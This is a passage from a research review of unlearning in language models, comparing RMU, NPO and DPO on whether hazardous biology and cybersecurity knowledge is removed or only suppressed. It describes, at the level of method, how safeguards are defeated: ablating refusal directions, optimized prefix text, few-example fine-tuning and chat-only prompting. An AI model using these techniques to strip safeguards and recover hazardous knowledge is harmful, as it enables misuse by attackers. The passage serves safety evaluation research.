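Surveys differ in how they distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods by what they are meant to do. They count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU as suppression, along with training a model to say "I don't know". Li and colleagues had presented RMU as removing hazardous knowledge from a model, so specialists disagree even about the method's aim. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, classify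 methods by the depth of their effect. They distinguish suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, defined as equivalence to a retrained model. They consider only true forgetting an adequate defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

### The retraining standard

Classical unlearning requires the same distribution of weights as retraining without the forget set would produce. In practice researchers relax this to

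$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau.$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution produced by randomness in training, and $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed. The distance measure Dist may compare weights or behaviour.

In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the term should be reserved for methods that meet this standard. They would classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and RMU and circuit breaking as obfuscation of internal representations. They classify training a model to refuse or to say "I don't know", including with DPO, as alignment, because it makes the model follow a policy about what it should say. In their view, WMDP measures whether a capability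 is suppressed and cannot show that a model matches a retrained one.

Their main reason is that the loose use of the word distorts evaluation. Many benchmarks count a wrong answer or a refusal on the forget set as success, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A retrained model might score lower, since it could still give partly correct answers based on its other training data. If the goal is to match the retrained model, a method can therefore score higher while being further from that goal.

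One objection is that retraining a large model for comparison is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be well defined even if it is hard to reach, and that researchers can use the best available substitute as long as they say so. But the standard also requires a definite forget set, which can be just as hard to supply. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) examines requests to stop a model reproducing a song or a book. Someone making such a request may not know which passages, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus support the behaviour, and hazardous biology is even harder to delimit than a song. Forget sets built by searching for matching text often led to only weak suppression. Choosing the texts with the evaluation in mind stopped the reproduction almost completely but damaged the model in other ways.

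A more serious problem for safety is that a retrained model may still know the answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this, saying that a correctly unlearned model should be able to give information that also appears elsewhere in the training data. That makes sense when someone withdraws their own records, but a model that can explain how to make a virus more transmissible is dangerous wherever it learned this. The standard protects the public only if the forget set covers every source of the knowledge.

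The behavioural version also doesn't account for how quickly a model relearns. Lee, Foote and colleagues' bilingual model would pass it on their texts but still relearn Korean unusually fast. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite set of prompts is not enough to show exact unlearning. Yoon and colleagues also recommend trying to recover the removed knowledge from both the unlearned model and the reference. They would tolerate the broad use of "unlearning" if researchers qualified the word and said what each method guarantees.

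### The safety standard

Łucki and colleagues use a different standard. They consider unlearning to have failed if at least one method can recover substantial accuracy on the target knowledge, either without changing the weights or after training on data with little or no information about that knowledge. They reject comparing outputs alone because a language model can store knowledge that never appears in its outputs.

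A correct answer to a question about a pathogen must come from knowledge already in the model's weights, from the input or from new training. If neither the input nor the new training could have supplied the answer, the knowledge must have been in the weights before that training. This inference requires neither a retrained model nor a list of every text that contains the knowledge.

A single success shows that unlearning failed, but unsuccessful attempts can't prove removal, however many there are, because a better test might succeed. The standard also doesn't define "substantial". The argument also assumes that the test itself adds nothing to the model, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

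### Probes and lenses

Some tests only read a model's activations, so they require access to its internals but change nothing. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. For a yes-or-no question it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to examples with known answers. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that hidden states retained knowledge that unlearning had suppressed in the output.

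A probe can learn the answers from its training examples, so researchers must keep questions related to those examples out of the test. Even if the probe succeeds on a fair test, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can conclude even less when a probe fails, because knowledge stored in the weights may never enter the activations on the tested texts. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models don't achieve high accuracy, yet other methods extract the knowledge.

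The logit lens needs no training. The researcher takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it into token scores with the matrix that the model normally applies after the last layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\, \text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Here $W_U$ is that final matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. On a WMDP question, the researcher compares the scores of A, B, C and D at each layer. If the correct letter scores highest at layer 20 but not at the last layer, something in the later layers is suppressing it.

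The logit lens reads middle layers as if they represented tokens much as the last layer does. Where they don't, it may miss a correct answer that is present. The tuned lens, which Epifantsev and colleagues used, corrects for this by learning a small translation for each layer. Neither lens can detect a stored fact that never entered the residual stream. Łucki and colleagues' summary figures use the best-scoring layer, so the scores are slightly too high, because the best of many layers scores well partly by luck.

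### Direction ablation

Direction ablation changes the activations while the model runs. It therefore requires control of the computation, which an ordinary customer doesn't have. The researcher first subtracts the average activations in one condition from those in another, for example on refused and accepted requests. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction $\hat d$. The researcher then removes it from every activation vector:

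$$h' = h - (\hat d \cdot h)\,\hat d.$$

Łucki and colleagues compared the protected and original models on hazardous questions and computed a separate direction for each layer. Access to the original model helps, but they also devised a version that works without it.

If removing the refusal direction recovers the answers, that is strong evidence that they were suppressed. The removal doesn't change the weights and is the same for every question, so it probably could not supply hundreds of different answers. Epifantsev and colleagues found some support for this when they removed the refusal direction from ordinary models answering multiple-choice questions. The models' letter choices hardly changed, which suggests that the direction carries a signal to refuse and no answer content.

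If ablating a direction doesn't disable the safeguard, the safeguard may depend on several directions. If it does, the direction may also have other roles. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested models with the refusal direction removed. They made measurably different decisions on a task that the original models had completed 10,800 times without refusing. Even if ablation works on both a refusal-trained and an unlearned model, that alone doesn't show that they share a mechanism, because each may depend on a different direction.

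A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one model or run into another. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses it to score how much forgotten knowledge is recoverable, with a model trained only on the retain set as the reference. *TULIP* (2026) notes that in such tests, a receiving model that already knows a fact may complete the answer by itself, so success doesn't show that the copied activations carried the fact.

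### Optimized input text

The automated search for text that defeats refusals can also test unlearning. The search usually requires the model's weights, but using the resulting text only requires placing it before a question. Łucki and colleagues optimized their text on six WMDP questions and then tested it on the whole set. If one text works on many questions, the safeguard depends on how the model processes its input.

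Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that the text itself might contain the answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a text of 100 tokens can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

$$1{,}300 \times 0.55 \times \log_2 4 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

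There is just enough room, but a text can't contain answers that were unavailable to the search that produced it. The answers to six questions amount to only 12 bits, so the rest of the information would have to come from somewhere else for the calculation to explain the results.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model until it had memorised WMDP-Bio, optimised a text on that model using seven questions, and gave the text to the version that had not memorised anything. That version's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the text added knowledge. This is possible, because the text was optimised on a model that contained all the answers. But the text may also have made a weak model better at giving knowledge it already had, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A good control would be to optimise a text in the same way on a model that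 never learned the subject.

The evidence on answer formats is more damaging. With optimized text, accuracy was 53.9% when measured by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when measured by checking the answers the model wrote out. The letter probabilities can show that a model has knowledge even when it is nearly useless to someone who wants explanations.

Feng and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which looks for the shortest input that makes a model produce a given text exactly. If a ten-token input produces a 100-token text, the model must have supplied most of the text. Finding such a short input is good evidence that the text is in the weights. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the underlying information is missing, since a model can store a fact without having memorised any particular wording.

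### Training on harmless and harmful text

Benign fine-tuning requires the weights or access to a fine-tuning service, as well as harmless text that contains none of the missing answers. Łucki and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and the biology retain set, with 5 to 1,000 samples.

However, training can raise a test score in other ways. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about these authors before this training, but its accuracy also rose on questions it had not seen. It may have learned what correct options tend to look like, or gained from overlap between questions about the same author. Researchers can control for such effects by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

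*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless text restores knowledge mainly when its sentences are similar in form to those in the forget set, and that covering a related subject matters less. Restoring knowledge this way is still evidence that the model had retained it, because a sentence pattern can't contain facts about viruses. But if one harmless text fails to restore the knowledge, another might still succeed.

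In relearning, the researcher trains the model directly on the forget set, which requires both the weights and the hazardous text. Because this text can also teach the answers, the useful measure is how quickly the score returns. Deeb and Roger see the lack of a reliable baseline as the main weakness. To judge whether fifty training steps is quick, one needs to know how many a model without the knowledge would need. Peleg and colleagues note that training such a model from scratch is usually too expensive. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow further training, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

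Deeb and Roger propose a test that relies less on a baseline. They collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Learning when one event happened can't teach the model when an unrelated one did, so if it gets the held-out years right, it must have retained them. The test depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP, whose questions often draw on the same information.

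### The share of the gap recovered

Results from different tests are easier to compare as a share of what the safeguard took away:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after the test} - \text{protected score}}{\text{original score} - \text{protected score}}.$$

In Łucki and colleagues' measurements, Zephyr-7B scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU, a gap of 34.5 points. A test that raised the score to 50% would recover 20.1 points, or 58% of the gap. Recovery ranges from 0% if the test leaves the score unchanged to 100% if it fully restores the original score.

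This differs from Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate", which divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. With the scores above, retraining that restored nothing would still give a recovery rate of 46%, because $29.9/64.4 = 0.46$. A recovery rate of 90% would mean recovering about 81% of the gap. Their measure has the advantage of accounting for any general improvement at answering questions, because the original model gets the same retraining.

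A share is unreliable when the gap is small. Two points of random error are about 6% of RMU's gap on biology but 17% of NPO's gap on cybersecurity, where NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's score by only about 12 points. Shares can also mislead if one method initially suppressed much more than another. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing versions of two methods that have nearly the same accuracy before the test.

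### Hard cases

The answer "I don't know" doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to say so. If anything, a consistent "I don't know" suggests extra training, because models that lack information often make up a plausible answer. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), for example, describes an unlearning method that explicitly trains the model to refuse, even partway through the original answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looks inside six models for differences between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a control in which an unchanged model is instructed to answer "I don't know". This model still has the knowledge, so any internal sign of forgetting that also appears in it can't be evidence of removal.

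Models unlearned with RMU often produce gibberish on hazardous topics, which fails the retraining standard because a retrained model would write fluent text. Gibberish also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, although it suggests this more than an apology does. Łucki and colleagues found input texts that restored much of a model's accuracy on WMDP, though it still couldn't hold a conversation. Other texts made it fluent again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. By their standard, the recovered accuracy means unlearning failed, even though someone chatting with the model would have gained little.

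An input filter can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), a method that Chris Yuhao Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a detector to spot questions about the forgotten subject and adds noise to them before they reach an unchanged model. ECO gets better WMDP results than RMU. If its outputs were close enough to those of a retrained model, it would pass a purely behavioural version of the retraining standard. Łucki and colleagues don't count it as unlearning, because the weights still contain the knowledge. They see no real difference between adding noise and returning a standard refusal. A filter can still be useful on a company's own servers, where users can't switch it off, but it offers no protection once someone has the weights.

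Fast relearning is hardest to interpret when the model still has related knowledge. A model that knows virology well but has never read about a particular hazard has much less to learn than one that knows no biology. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of suppression only if it is clearly faster than learning in a comparable model that never had the hazardous knowledge. If both models learn equally fast, the result is consistent with removal, but someone with the weights and a few papers could still easily restore the knowledge.

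## What each kind of model says when asked

When asked about restricted material, a refusal-trained model usually declines in a fluent sentence. An unlearned model may do the same, but it may also write nonsense or confidently give a false answer.

Fan and colleagues sort their twelve unlearning methods into three families. Divergence-driven methods, such as gradient difference and NPO, push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. Representation-misalignment methods, such as RMU and circuit breaking, disturb the model's activations. Rejection-based methods, such as DPO, train the model to give a replacement reply such as "I don't know". Only the rejection-based methods specify what the model should write instead of the answer.

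### Nonsense, refusals and confident errors

Fan and colleagues give an example from Llama-3 8B Instruct, using a WMDP-Bio question about the risks of synthesising viruses. The original model chose the correct option, B, while the NPO and RMU versions both chose D. When asked to write an answer instead, the NPO version repeated the string "@nate" and the RMU version wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone". The multiple-choice results show that both versions answered incorrectly, but not that their written answers were nonsense.

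Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade replies about the invented authors in TOFU. It gave marks out of ten for being fluent, being relevant, avoiding made-up information and not revealing the true answer. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these marks, which is close to zero if any one of them is. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO scored 7.3, NPO 1.0 and RMU 0.3. The grading favoured DPO because only refusals could earn high marks for relevance. Still, a fluent wrong answer would have scored well above 0.3. NPO scored above 4 on two smaller Llama models, so a method doesn't always produce the same style of reply.

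Methods that teach the model something false typically produce confident errors. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tested one such method, WHP+, on real people with Wikipedia pages. It generates passages about other people, replaces their names with the target's and trains the model on the result. Asked where Benedetto Varchi, a sixteenth-century Florentine historian, was born, the model answered New York City. It also placed Rantzau, the German birthplace of another target, in New York State.

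A model can still have knowledge that such answers don't show. Given five options, the WHP+ model picked the right one 36.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the original model and 20% for guessing. For one pair of people, it got 72% right, more than the original model's 49%. Yes-or-no questions couldn't test this model's knowledge, because it answered yes to every statement about a target, true or false.

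### Multiple-choice and written answers

Fan and colleagues tested written answers on WMDP-Bio by having a second model judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. The prompts still listed the four options and included two examples of the expected format, such as "C. tiger". The test therefore measures whether a model can write out the correct option, which is much easier than explaining the biology unaided.

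Even so, it distinguished models that multiple-choice scores did not. Models trained with NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but give considerably different written answers. The token scores help explain why. After NPO, the scores of A, B, C and D were close to zero and nearly equal, while meaningless tokens scored far higher. The multiple-choice test was therefore ranking four letters that the model would hardly ever have written. After RMU, the four letters kept scores in their usual range, but their order changed.

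Divergence-driven methods generally suppressed hazardous answers best in both formats, but they also damaged ordinary writing the most. NPO did much worse than RMU on tests of following instructions and solving school math problems. In one comparison where both models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, the NPO model also scored lower on MMLU, with 46% compared to 60% for the RMU model.

Rejection-based methods lowered multiple-choice accuracy least, which Fan and colleagues give as a main reason why few researchers use them for unlearning. The models' written answers varied much more. Within this family, DPO suppressed hazardous written answers best, and it kept the model's instruction-following and mathematics scores close to the original. One would expect this if the model still knows the answers but declines to write them. Fan and colleagues ranked representation misalignment first, rejection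 second and divergence last for balancing suppression with general ability.

### The cost of teaching false answers

A model that gives a plausible false answer is more pleasant to use than one that writes gibberish, and it doesn't reveal that anything is missing. But Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* that teaching false answers does more harm outside the targeted knowledge. They made Llama-3-8B forget well-known public figures and measured the "retain cost", which is the accuracy lost on other knowledge divided by the accuracy lost on the targets, so lower is better. They also measured how often the model avoided making things up (hallucinating) on unrelated questions.

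| Method | Accuracy on targets | Accuracy on other knowledge | Retain cost | Hallucination avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.3% | 92.1% | – | 70.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 65.7% |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 | 66.2% |
| DPO towards refusals | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 | 91.8% |
| DPO towards false answers | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 | 44.9% |
| Training on false passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 | 38.2% |

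Training on false passages made the model lose more of its other knowledge than of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. The two DPO models were trained with the same loss but different preferred answers, and only one mostly avoided hallucination. Ye and colleagues suspect that the refusal-trained model declined many harmless questions, which would inflate its 91.8% because refusing raises the score on this test. On Mistral-7B, DPO towards refusals lowered the score from 81.9% to 71.5%, while DPO towards false answers lowered it to 33.5%.

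Part of the problem is that the false passages contradict one another. Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one passage and in London in another. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages pulled the weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones. Ye and colleagues then wrote a consistent false biography for each person and checked every passage against it. This almost eliminated the conflicts and lowered accuracy on the targets from 48.8% to 37.6%, with little change in other knowledge. However, consistent passages take more work to prepare, and the model still learns to state falsehoods.

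### Unlearning that produces refusals

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, set out to remove hazardous abilities without harming the legitimate science next to them. The method first runs harmless technical questions through the model and records the activations entering certain weight matrices in the last quarter of its layers. It then finds the few directions that account for 95% of the activations' squared length, about 8% of the available dimensions on average. If $V$ contains these directions as columns, each matrix $W$ changes as follows:

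$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^\top).$$

If an activation $h$ lies entirely along the protected directions, $(I - VV^\top)h = 0$, so $W'h = Wh$ and the harmless computation stays the same. Real activations lie partly outside these directions, so the protection is approximate.

In the main version, gradient ascent on 800 passages about cybersecurity determines $\Delta W$. A cap on the loss keeps this training from diverging. None of the training texts contains a refusal. Ronchetti tested four models of three to four billion weights on 519 pairs of requests, one hazardous and one harmless, on similar subjects. Compliance is the share of hazardous requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

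| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% | 3.9% | 49.3% | 48.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% | 23.3% | 41.1% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% | 99.6% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% | 66.9% | 38.4% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 32.3% |

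In a separate test of Qwen, compliance fell from 17.9% to 1.5%. Its WMDP-Cyber score fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%, about 26 questions out of 1,987, so it kept about 95% of its margin above guessing. Qwen still answered all the harmless questions. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts.

The differences between the models suggest that whether unlearning adds refusals depends on how often the model already refused. Gradient ascent doesn't specify what should replace the text it suppresses. Qwen already refused more than three quarters of the hazardous requests, so a refusal was probably the most likely alternative for many of the rest. SmolLM3 almost never refused, and the same training gave it no new refusals. Ronchetti's explanation fits these results, but there are only four models, and SmolLM3 may simply have changed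 less. Granite's WMDP-Cyber score did fall close to chance, but its MMLU score also fell by 20 points, which looks like general damage.

This is the clearest case of a method called unlearning that behaves like refusal training. On Qwen, the new method changed what the model would write but left its multiple-choice knowledge nearly intact. RMU and NPO bring multiple-choice scores close to chance, so it is debatable whether the knowledge remains. The new method seems to have strengthened Qwen's existing refusal training without using any examples of refusal. However, the hazardous requests and the WMDP questions are different, so the comparison doesn't show the model refusing to state a particular fact that it can also pick out from a list.

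The new refusals also became less reliable when a single harmless question and answer came before the hazardous request. The protected model's compliance rose from 1.5% to 15.8%, compared with 37.4% for the original model. This test requires only a chat window. It can show that the model will still respond to a hazardous request in some contexts, but the compliance rate doesn't measure whether the responses are correct.

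Ronchetti also trained Qwen on 200 more cybersecurity passages, which requires access to the weights, and found no recovery of the WMDP-Cyber score in 100 steps. This is weak evidence of durability because there was little accuracy to recover. Half of the lost accuracy was about 0.6 points, or 12 questions.

A second version edits the weights in one calculation, with no training, and shows that the same geometric idea does not always produce refusals. It left Qwen's direct compliance at 18.7% and made Gemma comply more often, although it slightly lowered both models' WMDP-Cyber scores.

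### Erasing knowledge and refusing politely

Some researchers want both results, a model that has lost the knowledge and also says so coherently. Sun and colleagues' method, DF-MCQ, tries to get there without training on refusals. For each person to forget, a language model writes 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training then makes the model give every option the same probability. With $C$ options, the forget loss is

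$$\ell_f = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c \mid x_i)\,\big\|\,1/C\big],$$

where $P_\theta(c \mid x_i)$ is the probability of option $c$ for question $x_i$. The measure $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The method doesn't need to know which option is correct. A retain loss keeps the model's original probabilities on questions about other people.

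The resulting Llama-3.1-8B model refused 92.7% of open questions about the targets, typically saying it couldn't find any information on the person, while the WHP+ model refused 9.2%. On multiple-choice questions, DF-MCQ lowered accuracy to 18.9%, about chance level, and spread the probability almost evenly over the five options. Sun and colleagues also forced the model to answer yes or no. It agreed with 78% of true statements but also with 69% to 75% of the false statements in one set, so its answers showed a bias toward yes more than a clear ability to tell true from false.

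Training on option letters alone surprisingly led to refusals in ordinary conversation. However, Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so the high refusal rate is partly due to their choice of settings. They argue that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for the model to make the options equally likely. But the loss would also be zero if the model recognised the person's name and ignored what it knew. The model was supposed to keep its knowledge of related subjects, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 76.7% to 63.2%. The targets were individual people, and knowledge about them is much easier to separate from other knowledge than hazardous biology is.

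Yang and colleagues' Distinguishable Deletion takes a different route to the same goal. It uses a quantity called free energy, which they treat as a sign of whether the model has an answer. With the temperature set to one, as in their experiments, the energy is

$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If one token has a logit of 20 and the others have 0, the energy is about $-20$. If all of them have 0, it is about $-10.4$. Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. When the energy of a reply is above a threshold, the software replaces the reply with a prepared refusal that mentions the user's question.

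On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 64.6% to 25.7% and the WMDP-Cyber score from 39.2% to 27.4%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. In the same comparison, RMU reached 25.6% on WMDP-Bio but reduced MMLU to 49.4%. Li and colleagues reported an MMLU loss of only one point for RMU on this model, so a better-tuned RMU might have done as well or better. On TOFU, the energy threshold caught every question about the forgotten authors, even with adversarial prompts that require only chat access. When Yang and colleagues instead told an unchanged model to act as if it knew nothing about an author, such prompts cut detection from 72% to 49%.

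The method also resisted relearning better than others when researchers trained models again on Harry Potter text that the models had supposedly forgotten. A score for reproducing the text word for word rose from 0 to 13 out of 100, compared with 0 to 36 for gradient difference. This test requires access to the model's weights, and some of the rise may be new learning.

Low energy is an unreliable sign of knowledge, though. Adding 10 to every logit in the second example would lower the energy to about $-20.4$ but leave every token equally likely. Subtracting the same number from every logit would likewise raise the energy without changing any probability, so high energy can't establish that the knowledge is gone. The polite refusals are not evidence of that either, since they come from a rule that runs alongside the model, as an input filter does.

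### What replies can settle

Correct answers can show that a model still has knowledge, but no style of reply shows that the knowledge is gone. Ronchetti's Qwen model and Sun and colleagues' Llama model both usually decline questions about a forbidden subject, so they could look much the same to a user. But on a test that compares the probabilities of the answer letters, Qwen still scores 48%, while Llama does no better than guessing. Qwen's score is high enough to reject the idea that the method removed most of what the test covers. Llama's training may have removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

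## A direct comparison on one model

A fair comparison of unlearning and refusal training would apply both to the same model, target the same knowledge and run the same tests on the resulting models. Łucki and colleagues did this in a study that first appeared in 2024 and was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

### Three safeguards and five tests

The researchers used Zephyr-7B, which scores 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning or refusal training. For RMU, they used the version released by the WMDP group. They trained the NPO and DPO versions themselves, using about 10,000 questions generated from each of the WMDP document collections. The DPO version represents refusal training.

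The tests assume an attacker who has the protected model's weights and, in some cases, the original model too. Few attackers would have the original, but Łucki and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the safeguard away produces an equivalent. They used the logit lens, direction ablation and optimized input text, deleted the weights each safeguard most depends on, and fine-tuned each model on five examples from the forget set. Only the fine-tuning could teach a model anything new, and five examples can't cover the material behind 1,273 questions.

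| Test | RMU score | Gap recovered | NPO score | Gap recovered | DPO score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | – | 29.5% | – | 27.9% | – |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 6% | 38.6% | 26% | 48.2% | 56% |
| Direction ablation | 64.7% | 101% | 45.1% | 45% | 50.7% | 62% |
| Optimized input text | 53.9% | 70% | 46.0% | 47% | 49.0% | 58% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 70% | 40.4% | 31% | 50.4% | 62% |
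| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 94% | 47.4% | 51% | 57.3% | 81% |

For direction ablation, the shares come from this arithmetic:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{RMU:}\quad & \frac{64.7 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{34.8}{34.5} \approx 101\% \\
\text{NPO:}\quad & \frac{45.1 - 29.5}{64.4 - 29.5} = \frac{15.6}{34.9} \approx 45\% \\
\text{DPO:}\quad & \frac{50.7 - 27.9}{64.4 - 27.9} = \frac{22.8}{36.5} \approx 62\%
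\end{aligned}
$$

RMU's share exceeds 100% because the model scored 0.3 points higher than the original, a difference of about four questions.

### Refusal training falls between the unlearning methods

Every test except the logit lens recovered the most knowledge from the RMU model, the least from the NPO model, and an amount in between from the DPO model. NPO therefore resisted these tests better than DPO, and RMU resisted them worse. Both unlearning methods should have done better than DPO if unlearning removed knowledge and refusal training only hid it. Whether a safeguard is called "unlearning" is thus a poor guide to how well it will resist these tests.

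The highest share in each column matters more than the average, because knowledge that any one test recovers must have been in the weights. By that measure, RMU left in the weights essentially all the knowledge the benchmark can detect. DPO left at least four fifths of the knowledge it had appeared to remove, and NPO left at least half.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". Their results support this in that all three methods leave much of the knowledge in place. They don't show that the methods are equally easy to undo, since direction ablation recovered more than twice as much of the gap for RMU as for NPO.

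### The logit lens exception

The logit lens gives the opposite ranking for RMU. At its best layer, it recovered 6% of the gap for RMU, 26% for NPO and more than half for DPO, so both unlearning methods resisted this test better than refusal training did.

The paper's text reports that the logit lens reached 56% accuracy on the DPO model, but the main table gives 48.2%. No appendix table supports the 56% figure. A second set of results, with the questions formatted as a chat, gives 50.7%, and the appendix's 56.1% score for DPO is for direction ablation. The table's 48.2% is therefore the better figure, and it works out to 56% of the gap only by coincidence. The ranking would be the same with either number.

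RMU's two extreme results probably have the same explanation. In the original Zephyr-7B, the logit lens can read correct answers from about layer 19. RMU scrambles the activations much earlier, in layers 5 to 7, so the later layers don't receive the input they need to produce the answer, and the lens can't read it there. Direction ablation removes the scrambling, and the later layers, which RMU never altered, then work as before. Ablating the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7 restored the full score, and ablating only the one at layer 7 brought it to 56.7%.

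NPO and DPO don't depend on a single layer in this way. Ablating a direction at one layer brought them to 38% at most. In this respect, the NPO model is more like the refusal-trained model than like the other unlearned model, which makes sense because NPO's loss is DPO's loss with the refusal left out.

### Ten harmless examples

In the result that drew the most attention, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the retain set, which consists of ordinary biology and has no hazardous text. RMU's score rose to 61.6%, DPO's to 57.0% and NPO's to 52.7%, closing 92%, 80% and 66% of the gap. General ability on MMLU fell by less than two points. The NPO model recovered more from these ten harmless examples than it had from five hazardous ones. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models fully recovered.

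Ten such examples can't have supplied the recovered answers, but the result with 1,000 is a little less clear. Łucki and colleagues didn't give the unprotected model the same training, so some of the increase could come from better general knowledge of biology or more practice with the question format.

The seemingly unrelated fine-tuning examples also had the same format as the data each method had learned from, which was running text for RMU and multiple-choice questions for NPO and DPO. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests that this similarity matters. In its main experiment on TOFU, a model had unlearned the full names of several invented authors. Fine-tuning it on questions about other authors' full names brought the forgotten names back more readily than fine-tuning it on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs. Examples in a different format might therefore have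 been less effective at undoing the safeguards, which affects how easily someone could undo them by accident.

### Does NPO remove more?

NPO was the most robust of the three methods in the main table, except against the logit lens, where RMU did better. Łucki and colleagues say that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" and suggest that gradient ascent, on which it builds, might be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights. They also note that NPO lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%.

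The DPO model scored even lower on MMLU, at 49.7%, so general damage can't be the whole reason NPO held up better. Training on biology also lowered chemistry scores more with DPO than with NPO. After that training, the DPO model scored 28.6% on WMDP's chemistry questions and the NPO model scored 37.0%, while versions of both trained on cybersecurity scored about 41%. A model that has learned to refuse hazardous biology may also refuse chemistry that looks similar.

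A more likely explanation is that NPO trained the model harder than DPO did. The best settings Łucki and colleagues found for NPO used ten times DPO's learning rate and three passes through the data instead of two. Jain and colleagues had found in small models that larger training steps make an old ability harder to read from the activations. So NPO's robustness may come from its larger steps, its loss, or both, and the experiment can't separate them.

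Some tests may also have underestimated what the NPO model knew because they damaged the model. Direction ablation lowered its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, but left RMU's unchanged. On the version of NPO that targeted cybersecurity, the same test lowered the MMLU score to 25.6%, about what guessing would give, and the WMDP-Cyber score to 23.4%. When Łucki and colleagues ablated a direction at only one layer, the MMLU score stayed at 55.4% and the WMDP-Cyber score was 35.0%.

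The full recovery after 1,000 harmless examples is also evidence against deep unlearning. If NPO had removed half of the hazardous knowledge, general biology examples should not have restored all of it. NPO seems to make the knowledge harder to reach rather than remove it, which could still be useful.

### How stable the ranking is

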